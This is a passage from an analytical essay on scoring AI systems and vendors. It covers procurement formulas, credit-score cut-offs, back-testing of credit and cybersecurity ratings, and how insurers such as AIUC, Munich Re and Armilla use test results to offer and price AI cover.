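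Additional scanners also add less evidence if they make the same mistakes. If each scanner's score is typically off by 4 points and the errors are independent, the average of three is typically off by about 2.3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about 3.7, barely better than one scanner. Some correlation is likely because the scanners share a methodology.

According to Catteddu, to qualify, an organisation must keep the raw test results for audit, disclose when it is scoring its own or an affiliate's products, and get stable scores when it retests the same target. These safeguards are useful, particularly the audit trail, but a scanner's scores can be stable and still wrong. The testers also aren't entirely separate from the method's designers. Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, reports that Tumeryk's chief executive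 co-wrote the version 2 concept paper and helped develop the scoring.

### How a losing bid can change the winner

Buyers use a minimum score to decide which products are acceptable. To choose among those products, many buyers combine quality and price in another composite score. A common formula for the price part gives the lowest bid 100 points and every other bid 100 × lowest price ÷ its own price.

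In this example, safety counts for 60 percent and price for 40 percent. Prices are in thousands of dollars.

| Bidder | Safety score | Price | Total if only A and B bid | Total if C also bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 82.0 | 68.0 |
| B | 71 | 70 | **82.6** | 62.6 |
| C | 20 | 35 | – | 52.0 |

B narrowly beats A when they are the only bidders. If C also bids, A wins by 5.4 points, even though C comes last and nothing about A or B has changed.

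A overtakes B because C's low price halves both their price scores. B's advantage on price shrinks from 12 points to 6, while A's advantage on safety stays at 11.4. Any unsafe third bid below about $66,500 would have the same effect. A dishonest supplier in A's position could therefore win by persuading a friendly company to submit a cheap, hopeless bid.

A safety floor of 50 would disqualify C and make B the winner again, provided the buyer removes C before calculating the price scores. But a cheap bid that barely meets the floor could still reverse the order.

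A more reliable fix is to score prices against a fixed amount, such as a published budget, so that one bid can't affect the score of another. The buyer could also skip the price formula and decide how much each safety point is worth in dollars. A costs $30,000 more than B and scores 19 points higher, so it is the better choice if the buyer would pay more than about $1,600 per point. That value is hard to set, but the 60/40 formula also implies one, which changes depending on who else bids.

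### How public buyers score bids

Public buyers have to explain their choices to losing bidders, so they usually set out their method in advance. In the United Kingdom, the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires them to award a contract to the "most advantageous tender". They must describe how they will assess bids, say whether failing a criterion leads to disqualification, and indicate how important each criterion is, using percentages, a ranking or another method. A department buying an AI agent can therefore set a minimum privacy standard and weight the other criteria, as long as it announces both beforehand.

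US federal agencies have even more choice. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long allowed them to rate bids with numbers, colours or words such as "good" and "marginal". The Government Accountability Office, which hears protests from losing bidders, regularly describes such ratings as "merely guides for intelligent decision-making". An official can pick the lower-rated bid if the record contains a good reason.

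Agencies can also use a pure cut-off, in which the cheapest acceptable bid wins. With a minimum safety score of 70, B would win the contract in the example above, and A's extra 19 points would not affect the decision. In 2018, Congress told agencies to avoid this method where practicable when buying information technology and cybersecurity services.

The White House's guidance on buying AI doesn't prescribe a composite score. Memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, covers issues such as data rights and dependence on a single vendor. Under M-26-04, from December 2025, agencies buying language models must obtain documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards. Because a vendor either supplies these documents or doesn't, this works more like a minimum requirement than a weighted part of a score.

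Some of the most prominent federal AI purchases of 2025 weren't scored competitions. In August, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, announced offers of ChatGPT and Claude for $1 each per agency and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. The formula above would have given absurd results at these prices. Gemini would have scored 100 on price and the others 47, a difference of 21 points in the total. A rival charging $1 would have needed a safety score 35 points higher than Gemini's to offset the 53-cent difference in price.

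### Lending around a credit score of 620

Fixed cut-offs can also change how carefully people check what passes. The best-known evidence comes from US mortgages. Lenders use FICO scores, which run from 300 to 850, to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Many treated 620 as a cut-off.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig studied subprime loans that lenders had sold to investors. Among loans with little proof of the borrower's income, they found about twice as many to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below it. The loans just above the line defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often, although they should have been very slightly safer.

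They argued that lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored at least 620. Since someone else would bear the losses, lenders were less careful about checking things the score didn't capture, such as the borrower's job security. Below 620, lenders were more likely to have to keep the loan, so they checked more carefully.

Bubb and Kaufman disputed this in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). They traced the 620 line to guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages. In 1995, Freddie Mac had told lenders to be especially careful with applicants below that score. Careful checks cost money, so a lender might reserve them for riskier applicants even if it planned to keep every loan. Bubb and Kaufman also found groups of loans in which defaults jumped at 620 but the share that lenders sold did not. This is hard to reconcile with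 the idea that easier sales caused the jump.

The dispute matters a great deal for judging whether selling loans made lenders careless, but less to a buyer of AI systems, because both sides agree that lenders screened less carefully above the line. A purchasing department could easily do the same. Suppose 20 of every 100 products have a serious flaw that the score misses, and a manual review finds half of these flaws. If the department reviews products that score 74 and rejects those with known flaws, 10 of the 90 it accepts will be flawed, or 11 percent. If it accepts products that score 75 without a review, 20 percent will be flawed, so the products with the higher score would be the worse purchases.

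### Credit ratings in federal rules

A cut-off has wider effects when regulators adopt it. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using credit ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. Rules for banks and money-market funds later relied on ratings too. This gave investors a reason to care about a bond's rating even if they disagreed with it, and a downgrade could push many of them to sell at once. During the financial crisis, rating agencies downgraded thousands of mortgage securities, including many they had rated triple-A.

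The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules and to substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Under the replacement rule for national banks, a bank has to determine for itself that the risk of default is low and that it can expect full repayment on time. It may consult a rating but can't rely on it alone.

Removing credit ratings from rules doesn't necessarily make the rules stricter. State insurance regulators replaced ratings for mortgage securities with estimates of expected losses from outside modelling firms. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found that insurers then had to hold much less capital against these securities than the old system would have required.

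AI ratings could become entrenched without any regulator's involvement. If many large buyers and insurers wrote "at least a B from RiskRubric" into their contracts, a change in RiskRubric's scoring weights could disqualify a product under all those contracts at once. Buyers who set their own minimums for each job would be less exposed, but they would have to do more of the work themselves.

### The case for a fixed cut-off

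Despite these problems, a cut-off has advantages over case-by-case judgment. It takes almost no effort to apply and treats two products with the same score alike. It also makes favouritism harder. A manager who assesses each bid from scratch can usually find a reason to pick a favoured supplier, but accepting a score of 68 is hard to justify when the published minimum is 75.

Public AI ratings weaken this protection, because a buyer can look up the scores before writing the tender. A manager who prefers a product that scores 86 can set the minimum at 85. Requiring a written reason for the minimum would help, as would using the same minimum for all purchases of the same kind.

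A buyer can also keep most of the savings without treating a score of 74 very differently from a score of 75. If scores are typically off by two points, the buyer could accept products above 79, reject those below 71 and review the rest. A product whose true score was below 75 would then have less than a 3 percent chance of being accepted without review. Products above 79 would still get less scrutiny, as the loans above 620 did, so the buyer should also review a random sample of them.

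## Whether scores predict losses

A cut-off is worth enforcing only if products above it cause fewer losses than products below it. To check, an analyst records every product's score on one date, counts the losses over the next year or two, and compares loss rates across score bands. Back-testing is the same check done afterwards with archived scores.

Comparing the bands with one another tests a score's discrimination. Comparing each band's loss rate with the rate its score implied tests its calibration.

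Analysts often express discrimination as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen firm with a loss had a worse score than a randomly chosen firm without one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The Gini ratio moves the same information to a scale on which guessing gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 100 percent:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so neither can reveal that an insurer is charging half of what it should.

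### Credit ratings and default records

Rating agencies test every year how well their ratings predicted defaults. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (Serino and Kraemer, 2025) reports that 130 of the companies that defaulted in 2024 had a rating at the start of the year, and that 97 of these were already in the lowest category, CCC/C. It gives a one-year Gini ratio of 89.4 percent, which corresponds to an AUC of about 95 percent. For US companies, the average Gini ratio since 1981 is lower, at 80.7 percent, according to S&P Global Ratings.

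How accurate the ratings appear depends heavily on their date. About 75 percent of the 130 defaulters were in the lowest category in January, but 92 percent were there just before they defaulted, because S&P downgraded some of them during the year. A test that used the last rating before default would overstate how useful the ratings were to anyone who had to decide in January. Ratings also separate defaulters from other firms less well over longer periods. For financial firms, S&P Global Ratings found an average Gini ratio of 80 percent over one year and 60 percent over seven.

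Calibration is harder, even for credit ratings. S&P Global reports that 0.34 percent of companies rated AAA defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49 percent of AAA structured finance securities, which are built from pools of loans. An investor who applied the corporate rate to those securities would have underestimated their risk by a factor of about ten. Default rates also move with the economy, and can change a lot in a year when ratings barely change. The number of defaults worldwide fell by 19 percent in 2025 (S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*).

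### Cybersecurity ratings and breaches

Bitsight rates organisations from 250 to 900, with higher ratings indicating better security. Fagan's *From the Server Room to the Board Room* describes Bitsight's own early test, which compared the ratings of 27,458 companies with 2,671 breaches from a database kept by the insurance consultancy Advisen. Companies rated 400 or lower were more than five times as likely to have had a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or higher. Bitsight also cites an analysis by the risk-modelling firm Verisk, which put the probability of a breach at under 1 percent for ratings of 700 or more and nearly 3 percent for ratings below 500.

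Company size could explain part of a gap like this. Large companies have more computers to attack, and their breaches are more likely to make the news. Bitsight also counts past breaches in its rating, so if an analyst looks up a rating after a breach, the breach may have caused the low rating.

Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, dealt with both problems reasonably well. They used only ratings from before each breach, and their model compared each US hospital with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as size and ownership. A rating one point higher was associated with 0.6 percent lower odds of a breach. At that rate, a rating 100 points lower would mean about 1.8 times the odds.

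Their probabilities are much less useful. A hospital rated 400 had an estimated 38 percent chance of a breach in a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 to 74 percent. Choi and Johnson built their sample from 257 hospitals that had suffered a breach and 331 similar ones that hadn't, so breaches were far more common in it than among hospitals generally. The 257 were only about 5 percent of the roughly 4,800 hospitals on their original list, and their breaches were spread over six years.

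For its first back-test, SecurityScorecard analysed 99,076 organisations and 2,228 breaches from 2017 to 2019 and adjusted the weights of its ten factors to fit the breaches better. With the new weights, organisations graded F were about 7.7 times as likely to have had a breach as those graded A. Sohval (2024), in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*, repeated the exercise with 16,583 breaches and an equal number of unbreached organisations with similar digital footprints. This time the company weighted more than 200 individual measurements, and the ratio rose to 13.8.

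Matching organisations by footprint improves on Bitsight's early comparison. But Sohval doesn't describe testing the new weights on breaches that weren't used to set them. With 33,000 organisations and about 200 weights, chance patterns probably inflate the ratio only slightly. A more serious concern is that attackers change their methods, so weights that fit 2019 to 2023 may fit 2026 less well. Sohval also averaged each organisation's measurements from four weeks before to four weeks after the estimated date of the breach, so some measurements may reflect the breach's effects. And because the sample was designed so that half the organisations had suffered a breach, the study can't test calibration.

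Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, a report that Bitsight published in 2022, is more independent. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of cyber incidents and claims from 2018 to 2021, which it didn't share with Bitsight. It found that the overall rating and 13 of its components had a statistically significant correlation with incidents. How quickly an organisation fixes known flaws had the strongest correlation.

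The report doesn't give the size of any of the correlations. In a sample this big, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 180,000 organisations in each of two groups, for instance, the difference between incident rates of 1.0 and 1.1 percent would easily be significant, but hardly any insurer would change a premium because of it.

Bitsight has also overstated the significance of an academic paper. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used Bitsight's 2015 data on nearly 37,000 organisations to test whether externally visible weaknesses correlated with botnet infections, which let criminals control computers remotely. Peer-to-peer file sharing had a strong correlation of 0.73 with infections, while the correlations for the other four measures were only 0.14 to 0.18 in absolute value.

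Campanelli cited a paper by Edwards and colleagues as support for Bitsight's ratings in a post on the company's blog, *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings' Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*. But Edwards and colleagues didn't test the overall rating. Their main outcome was infections, which are themselves part of the rating, and they measured these in the same year as the weaknesses. They also looked at a small set of breaches and found more of them at organisations with file sharing or infections, but they called this work preliminary. One of the researchers, Jacobs, worked for Bitsight at the time.

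The paper reports that organisations with file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee, other things being equal, but in its equation that figure applies to an organisation that shares one file per employee. About 90 percent of the organisations with file sharing had fewer than 0.02 shared files per employee, and at that level the same equation gives a ratio of about 12.

### What predicts insurance claims

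Insurers care more about claims than about news of breaches. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) compared over 1,000 cyber claims with Bitsight's scan data on more than 62,000 companies. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, built its own model from this data, so the study didn't test Bitsight's published rating. When the model used only the scan data, the worst-scoring fifth of companies were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the best-scoring fifth. Adding facts such as revenue, industry and country raised the ratio to 6.93.

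The model identified the worst fifth of companies well but did poorly at separating the rest. Companies with excellent visible security made about as many claims as those whose security was merely good. If AI scores behave the same way, a buyer can use them to exclude the weakest products but has little reason to pay much more for a product that scores 93 than for one that scores 88. Gallagher Re estimates that excluding the worst fifth of companies would have cut an insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, by about 16 percent.

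Revenue was the best single predictor, although higher revenue isn't a security weakness. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) found that measures of a firm's customer reviews also help to predict its cyber risk. An insurer can use any predictor that works, but a buyer who wants to know whether a vendor protects its data learns less from a score that partly reflects the vendor's size or its customers' opinions.

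Some measures that seem likely to predict losses don't. *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* (Roddel, 2018) describes University of Notre Dame research which found that hospitals using more security systems did not have fewer breaches. Perhaps hospitals that faced more attacks bought more systems, or the systems helped them notice breaches. Either way, people using a scheme that gives points for each safeguard can't assume that higher scores mean lower losses.

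A score that predicts one kind of loss may not predict another. Whitehouse, Luo and Morrison (2025), in *Moody’s and Fortune 500 company*, compared Moody's data with an insurer's claims for general liability, professional and financial cover. Companies' probability of defaulting on their debts differed little between policies with and without claims, but their age and number of employees differed noticeably.

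In *Scoring the Unscorables*, Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025) found a similar problem in cybersecurity. They predicted incidents from the technologies visible on an organisation's website, such as its content management system. Their model reached an AUC of 92.3 percent on a general database of cyber incidents. When they tested the same model on ransomware attacks, in which criminals demand payment to restore data or refrain from publishing it, the AUC fell to 79.3 percent.

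Sarabi and colleagues also describe their model as well calibrated, which is true only within their sample, where about three in ten organisations had suffered an incident. If the true rate in an insurer's portfolio were 1 percent, a model output of 50 percent would correspond to a risk of about 2 percent. An insurer could make that correction only if it already knew the portfolio's incident rate.

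### Five times the risk, but usually no breach

Suppose a rater puts 100 firms in a low band and 900 in a high band, and the low band has five times the breach rate.

| | Low band | High band |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 100 | 900 |
| Breach rate | 10% | 2% |
| Firms with a breach | 10 | 18 |
| Firms without a breach | 90 | 882 |

An insurer can use these breach rates without knowing which firms will suffer breaches, as long as it insures many firms and the rates hold. If a breach costs it $200,000 on average, the expected cost is $20,000 for a firm in the low band and $4,000 for one in the high band.

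If a buyer choosing a single vendor treats a low score as proof of danger, they will usually reject a vendor that would have had no breach, because nine in ten low-scored firms have none. A high score does not rule out a breach either, since 18 of the 28 breaches happen in the high band. A buyer with ten high-scored vendors has an 18 percent chance of at least one breach, if breaches are independent.

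The buyer should still prefer the high-scored vendor if the two are otherwise equal, but "five times as likely" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The AUC in this example is 63 percent, and the Gini ratio is 26 percent, compared with 89 percent for credit ratings.

### How many policies a test of AI scores would need

Suppose an insurer covers 300 AI agents for a year and receives no claims. The formula for a run of trials without errors puts the yearly claim rate's 95 percent upper confidence limit at 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 percent. If each claim would cost $500,000, the expected cost per policy could be between almost nothing and about $5,000. One year without claims on 300 policies therefore doesn't justify a very low premium.

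Comparing two bands takes more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between claim rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, an insurer needs about this many policies in each band:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Yearly claim rates | Policies needed in each band |
|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 135 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
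| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 |

A test with a few hundred policies could confirm that very bad agents cause more claims than good ones, but it would probably miss a doubling of the claim rate from 2 to 4 percent. Even a large insurer might not have enough policies to test whether scores predict rare, expensive losses.

These numbers concern discrimination only. To estimate a 2 percent claim rate in one score band to within half a percentage point, an insurer needs about 3,000 policies in that band, and it still has to estimate what a claim costs. The formula treats policies as independent. If many of the agents run on the same language model and one flaw could affect them all, the insurer needs more policies.

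Collecting data for several years would help if the agents stayed the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that the length of the tasks coding agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or increases eightfold over a one-year policy. By the time an insurer has counted the claims, it may be selling cover for very different agents. The paper concludes that insurers can't rely on past losses alone.

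### What AI loss data exist

AI systems have already caused losses. Trout and colleagues mention refund policies that AI systems invented in 2022 and lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But most of the insurance exposure is in what they call "silent coverage", meaning cyber, professional and general liability policies that cover AI losses but whose premiums don't account for them. An insurer that paid for an AI agent's bad advice may have filed the claim as ordinary professional negligence. Someone would have to reread old files to find such claims, and the files may not record which model the agent used.

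Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data in an incident database with standard categories. They point to CyberAcuView, which cyber insurers set up in 2021 after years of keeping their data to themselves. They argue that pooling should be easier for AI because sharing how often a model invents facts, for example, gives attackers little help and identifies no customers. The paper's lead author works for the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and that company would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. But the paper's contributors also include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali.

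Public incident databases can show which kinds of failure happen and how bad they can get, which is useful for designing tests and policy wording. They can't be used to calculate a claim rate because, as with CORTEX's incident counts, nobody knows how many similar systems ran without a reported failure. Trout and colleagues partly address this by comparing an index of incidents with an index of AI use, which can suggest whether incidents are growing faster than use. To test a score, an analyst would also need each failed system's score from before the failure and the scores of comparable systems that didn't fail.

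The published material on the main AI schemes offers little evidence that scores predict losses. Cowbell announced its AI factors without loss data, AIVSS uses a mitigation multiplier set by consensus, and RiskRubric's launch results covered models' scores but not any later losses. An insurer may have run a private test, but buyers can't rely on unpublished results.

Trout and colleagues suggest using performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data" in the meantime. They note that insurers have previously priced a new technology with little loss history. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000.

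The example shows that expert judgment can beat a formal estimate, but it's only one case, and an estimate of the right order of magnitude could still be several times too high or too low. Test results are better than nothing for setting a first price, provided the insurer limits its possible losses while it learns whether those results predict claims.

Scores could be tested faster against smaller, more common failures, much as Edwards and colleagues used infections instead of breaches. For a refund agent, these could include wrong payments that staff later reversed. If 20 percent of high-scored agents and 30 percent of low-scored ones had such a failure in a year, about 290 agents in each band would be enough to detect the difference. However, an agent's small mistakes may only weakly predict its chance of causing a very large loss.

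An insurer that wants to run either test has to save each agent's score and setup when it issues the policy. RiskRubric, for example, rescans monthly, so a score looked up only after a claim could easily differ from the one the insurer relied on.

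## How insurers use scores to offer and price cover

Suppose the vendor of Agent X applies for a year of liability insurance, in case the agent leaks a customer's address or gives costly wrong advice. The insurer has to decide what to ask, whether to offer cover, the most it will pay, what to exclude, what to charge and whether to renew. Test results could affect any of these decisions, but insurers have explained how they use them for only a few.

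### From application to renewal

Gathering information is the first step and the best documented. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018, under the name aiSure. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company first examines how the developer built the model and looks for weaknesses such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a set of slides by a Munich Re underwriter, adds that the review covers stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Comparing subsets could show, for instance, that a refund agent is accurate in English but poor in Spanish.

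Other insurers emphasize paperwork more. Chubb advises companies to document who is responsible for their AI and to strengthen their checks on AI suppliers before renewing their policies.

An insurer may use a test result to decide whether to offer cover at all. ElevenLabs credits its AIUC-1 certificate with making its insurance policy possible. Chaucer, which insures through the Lloyd's of London market, works with Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems and arranges cover for them. Such assessments are described as "essential for underwriting complex AI risks" in the profile of Armilla included in a Chaucer press release. Neither example shows an insurer rejecting an applicant because of a bad result.

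The limit is the most a policy will pay. Armilla raised its maximum to $25 million in January 2026. Published limits apply to a whole product, so they don't show whether applicants with better scores get higher limits.

Some policies include a measurement in the contract. In February 2026, Munich Re and the insurer Mosaic announced cover of up to €15 million for models that miss an agreed performance standard (Reinsurance News). Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold depends on the model and on what its vendor has guaranteed to the customer. A letter grade would be little use here because the contract needs one precisely defined indicator. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, describes a more common approach, in which insurers add AI risks to existing policies but attach conditions or a lower limit.

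At renewal, the insurer can ask for new tests. AIUC-1 already requires technical tests every quarter. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, points out that there is no public procedure for a vendor that fails a quarterly test. Before buying insurance, a vendor should ask whether its cover continues if it loses its AIUC-1 certificate.

### What AIUC-1 requires

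AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is the clearest attempt to build a rating and an insurance policy around the same tests. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the company sent to an international body of financial authorities in July 2026, lists all 51 requirements.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
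| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer from seeing another's data |
| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authority |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before releasing it |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks |

Each requirement has one or more controls, which are specific things a vendor can do to meet it. Limebear counts 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, depending on what the agent does.

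Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. These tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, misuse of tools, and any other risks specific to the product. AIUC runs the tests itself, and auditors it has accredited check the controls. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

AIUC gives the example of an unauthorized refund. To prevent one, the vendor restricts which payment tools the agent can use, caps its transactions and records every use of a tool. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so Agent X could hold the certificate while paying refunds that nobody approves. That may be reasonable for refunds of up to $200, but an insurer would want to know the cap, which the certificate doesn't state.

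Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. It starts with a search for gaps, which the vendor fixes before the technical tests and the audit. AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that up to 25 percent of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round of testing, and that this rate often falls by 90 percent after the vendor adds safeguards. The podcast's host has invested in AIUC.

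A fall in the attack success rate from 25 to 2.5 percent is a big improvement, but 25 of every 1,000 such attacks would still succeed. The podcast's host also raised a study in which human attackers eventually got past every defence, even those that had stopped a fixed set of attacks. Kvist replied that the quarterly tests draw on new incidents and research, and that deciding when to stop testing is a judgment call.

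A certificate shows even less of these results than a composite score does, because an agent either gets one or doesn't. Suppose the pass mark for one kind of attack were a 5 percent failure rate. Agents that failed 0.5 percent and 4.9 percent of the time would get the same certificate, although the second was almost ten times as likely to fail. A 0–100 score could show some of that difference.

AIUC itself warns that certification "should not be treated as synonymous with assurance", because meeting a list of criteria is different from showing that the safeguards work in a particular buyer's setup.

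### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The 5,835 tests behind it covered 14 categories of risk, an average of about 417 per category. If an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, its failure rate on similar attempts could still be as high as 0.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The announcement gives no pass rates, so it is unclear how close ElevenLabs came to this. It also omits the insurer's name, the policy limit and the premium.

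Other accounts add some details but are not very reliable. Mindgard says, without giving a source, that Beazley has been named as an insurer working with AIUC. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional article by whyyoushouldjoin, mentions limits of up to $50 million.

ElevenLabs says its platform runs more than three million voice agents. Its certificate doesn't automatically cover all of them. Customers who build an agent on the platform start with up to 75 percent of the certification requirements met and must meet the rest themselves. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its agent in four weeks. A retailer that buys a voice agent should therefore ask whether the certificate and the insurance policy cover that agent or only the platform.

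### From test results to a premium

Kvist and Dattani argue that red-teaming can stand in for some of the claims data that insurers lack. The tests show how an agent fails and how often, and insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a data leak or a court case. Insurers can put the test results and the cost estimates into a pricing model.

The calculation also depends on how often people will try to make the agent fail. In testing, Agent X wrongly agreed to 12 percent of refund requests and Agent Y to 18 percent. Suppose 1,000 customers a year ask each agent for a refund they aren't owed, averaging $80.

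| Attempts per year | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $9,600 | $14,400 |
| 5,000 | $48,000 | $72,000 |

Agent Y costs the insurer one and a half times as much as Agent X, regardless of the number of attempts. Good tests can therefore justify a higher premium for Agent Y even when the insurer doesn't know the right premium for either agent. To set the actual premiums, the insurer has to estimate the number of attempts from the vendor's records or from experience with similar agents.

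Munich Re's performance cover avoids part of this problem by insuring something the vendor can measure continuously. According to Munich Re, the model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium.

Suppose two vendors each promise that their fraud detector will miss no more than 5 percent of frauds in a year, and each has a policy that pays $1 million if it misses more. Both detectors miss 4 percent on average, but the first detector's miss rate typically varies by 0.5 percentage points from year to year and the second's by 1.5. If the variation follows a bell curve, the first detector exceeds the 5 percent limit in about 2 percent of years and the second in about 25 percent. The expected payout is about $23,000 a year on the first policy and $252,000 on the second, although a score based on average accuracy would rate the two detectors equally.

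This method depends on the future resembling the past. Prosiegel describes two ways it may not. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because the detector's owner starts serving customers in another country. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, perhaps because criminals start imitating the spending patterns of honest customers.

Armilla's policy covers a wider range of failures. According to Insurance Business' *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance*, it covers losses from false answers, declining performance and other departures from expected behavior, as well as the cost of defending a lawsuit. Such varied failures are harder to price from a single indicator, so a broader assessment makes more sense.

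| Insurer or partner | Main evidence | What the cover is for | Stated role of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Development process and past performance | Underperformance and some liability | Determine the premium |
| Armilla | Assessment of the AI system | Liability for AI failures | Inform underwriting |
| AIUC | Audit and adversarial tests | Failures of AI agents | Affect the premium |
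| Cowbell | Data from connected systems | Cyber losses | Feed into a risk rating |

None of these statements includes a figure, such as 10 percent off for moving from a C to a B. US insurers have to file their rates for many kinds of policy with state regulators, and a filing could include such a discount. But specialist insurers, including those at Lloyd's, often sell in the United States as surplus lines insurers, which generally don't have to file their rates. A vendor deciding whether to pay for certification should therefore ask for quotes with and without the certificate. Kvist and Dattani put the cost of certification at five or six figures a year, so a small discount might not cover it.

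### How a score can reduce adverse selection

Adverse selection occurs when the people most eager to buy insurance are the most likely to claim, and the insurer can't tell them apart from the rest. Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" describes the same problem in the market for used cars.

Suppose half of all agents have a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 claim each year and the other half have a 3 percent chance. Their expected annual costs are $5,000 and $15,000. Vendors know which kind they have, but the insurer doesn't. Vendors of the safer agents will pay up to $8,000 for cover, and vendors of the riskier ones will pay up to $20,000.

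If the insurer charges every vendor the average of $10,000, the safe vendors won't buy. Only the risky ones remain, so the insurer has to raise the price to $15,000. The safe vendors then go without insurance they would have bought at a fair price.

A test can help even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose 80 percent of safe agents and 30 percent of risky ones pass. The average risk among those that pass is about 1.5 percent, so the insurer can cover them for about $7,700. Most safe vendors can now buy insurance, but the fifth that fail the test still can't, because the price for the group that fails starts at about $12,800 and rises to $15,000 once the safe vendors drop out.

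The test works only if it reveals what the vendor knows. A vendor might plan to double the agent's refund limit next month, which no test of the current agent would show. The vendor might also run the test privately several times and show the insurer only the best result. The insurer can guard against this selective reporting by choosing the tester and asking for every result.

Adverse selection may also be a smaller problem than theory suggests. In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000), Chiappori and Salanié studied new drivers in France and found that, after accounting for what insurers already knew, those who bought more cover didn't have noticeably more accidents. Vendors may likewise understand their own agents too poorly to exploit what they know. If so, testing is still useful, because both sides learn something new from it.

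### How a score can reduce moral hazard

Moral hazard arises after the sale, when policyholders take less care because someone else will pay. Suppose the vendor of Agent X pays a part-time reviewer $40,000 a year, and the reviewer's work lowers the expected cost of claims from $60,000 to $10,000. Without insurance, the vendor gains $10,000 by keeping the reviewer. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it gains $40,000 by letting the reviewer go, and the insurer's expected costs rise by $50,000.

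Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay part of every loss. In this case, a half share wouldn't be enough, because the vendor would pay $25,000 more in losses but still save $40,000. Its share would have to be above 80 percent, which would leave it with very little insurance.

The insurer can instead watch for the change and charge for it. If the premium rose by $50,000 when the reviewer left, the vendor would keep the reviewer. An insurer can't do this with a score from the day of the application, but might be able to with repeated tests or live data. AIUC recommends a new assessment after any important change to an agent's tools, permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds. Cowbell's connectors could in principle detect such a change sooner than a quarterly test.

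Both methods can miss changes that matter. For example, a reviewer may stay on the payroll but start approving every refund without reading the request, and the agent's test results would stay the same. An insurer can catch some of these changes by comparing how often reviewers reject refunds each quarter.

### When many policies fail together

Even with a perfect score for every agent, an insurer wouldn't know how much it could lose in a bad year, because a single flaw can lead to claims on many policies (accumulation risk).

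The table compares three portfolios of 1,000 policies. Every policy has a 2 percent chance of a claim each year. In the first portfolio, the claims are independent. In the second, the insured agents are split equally among four language models. Each model fails independently in 2 percent of years, and a failure causes a claim on every agent built on that model. In the third, all the agents are built on one such model.

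| Portfolio | Average claims | Standard deviation | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 4.4 | More than 35 claims, less than once in 1,000 years |
| Four models | 20 | 70 | At least 250 claims, about once in 13 years |
| One model | 20 | 140 | 1,000 claims, once in 50 years |

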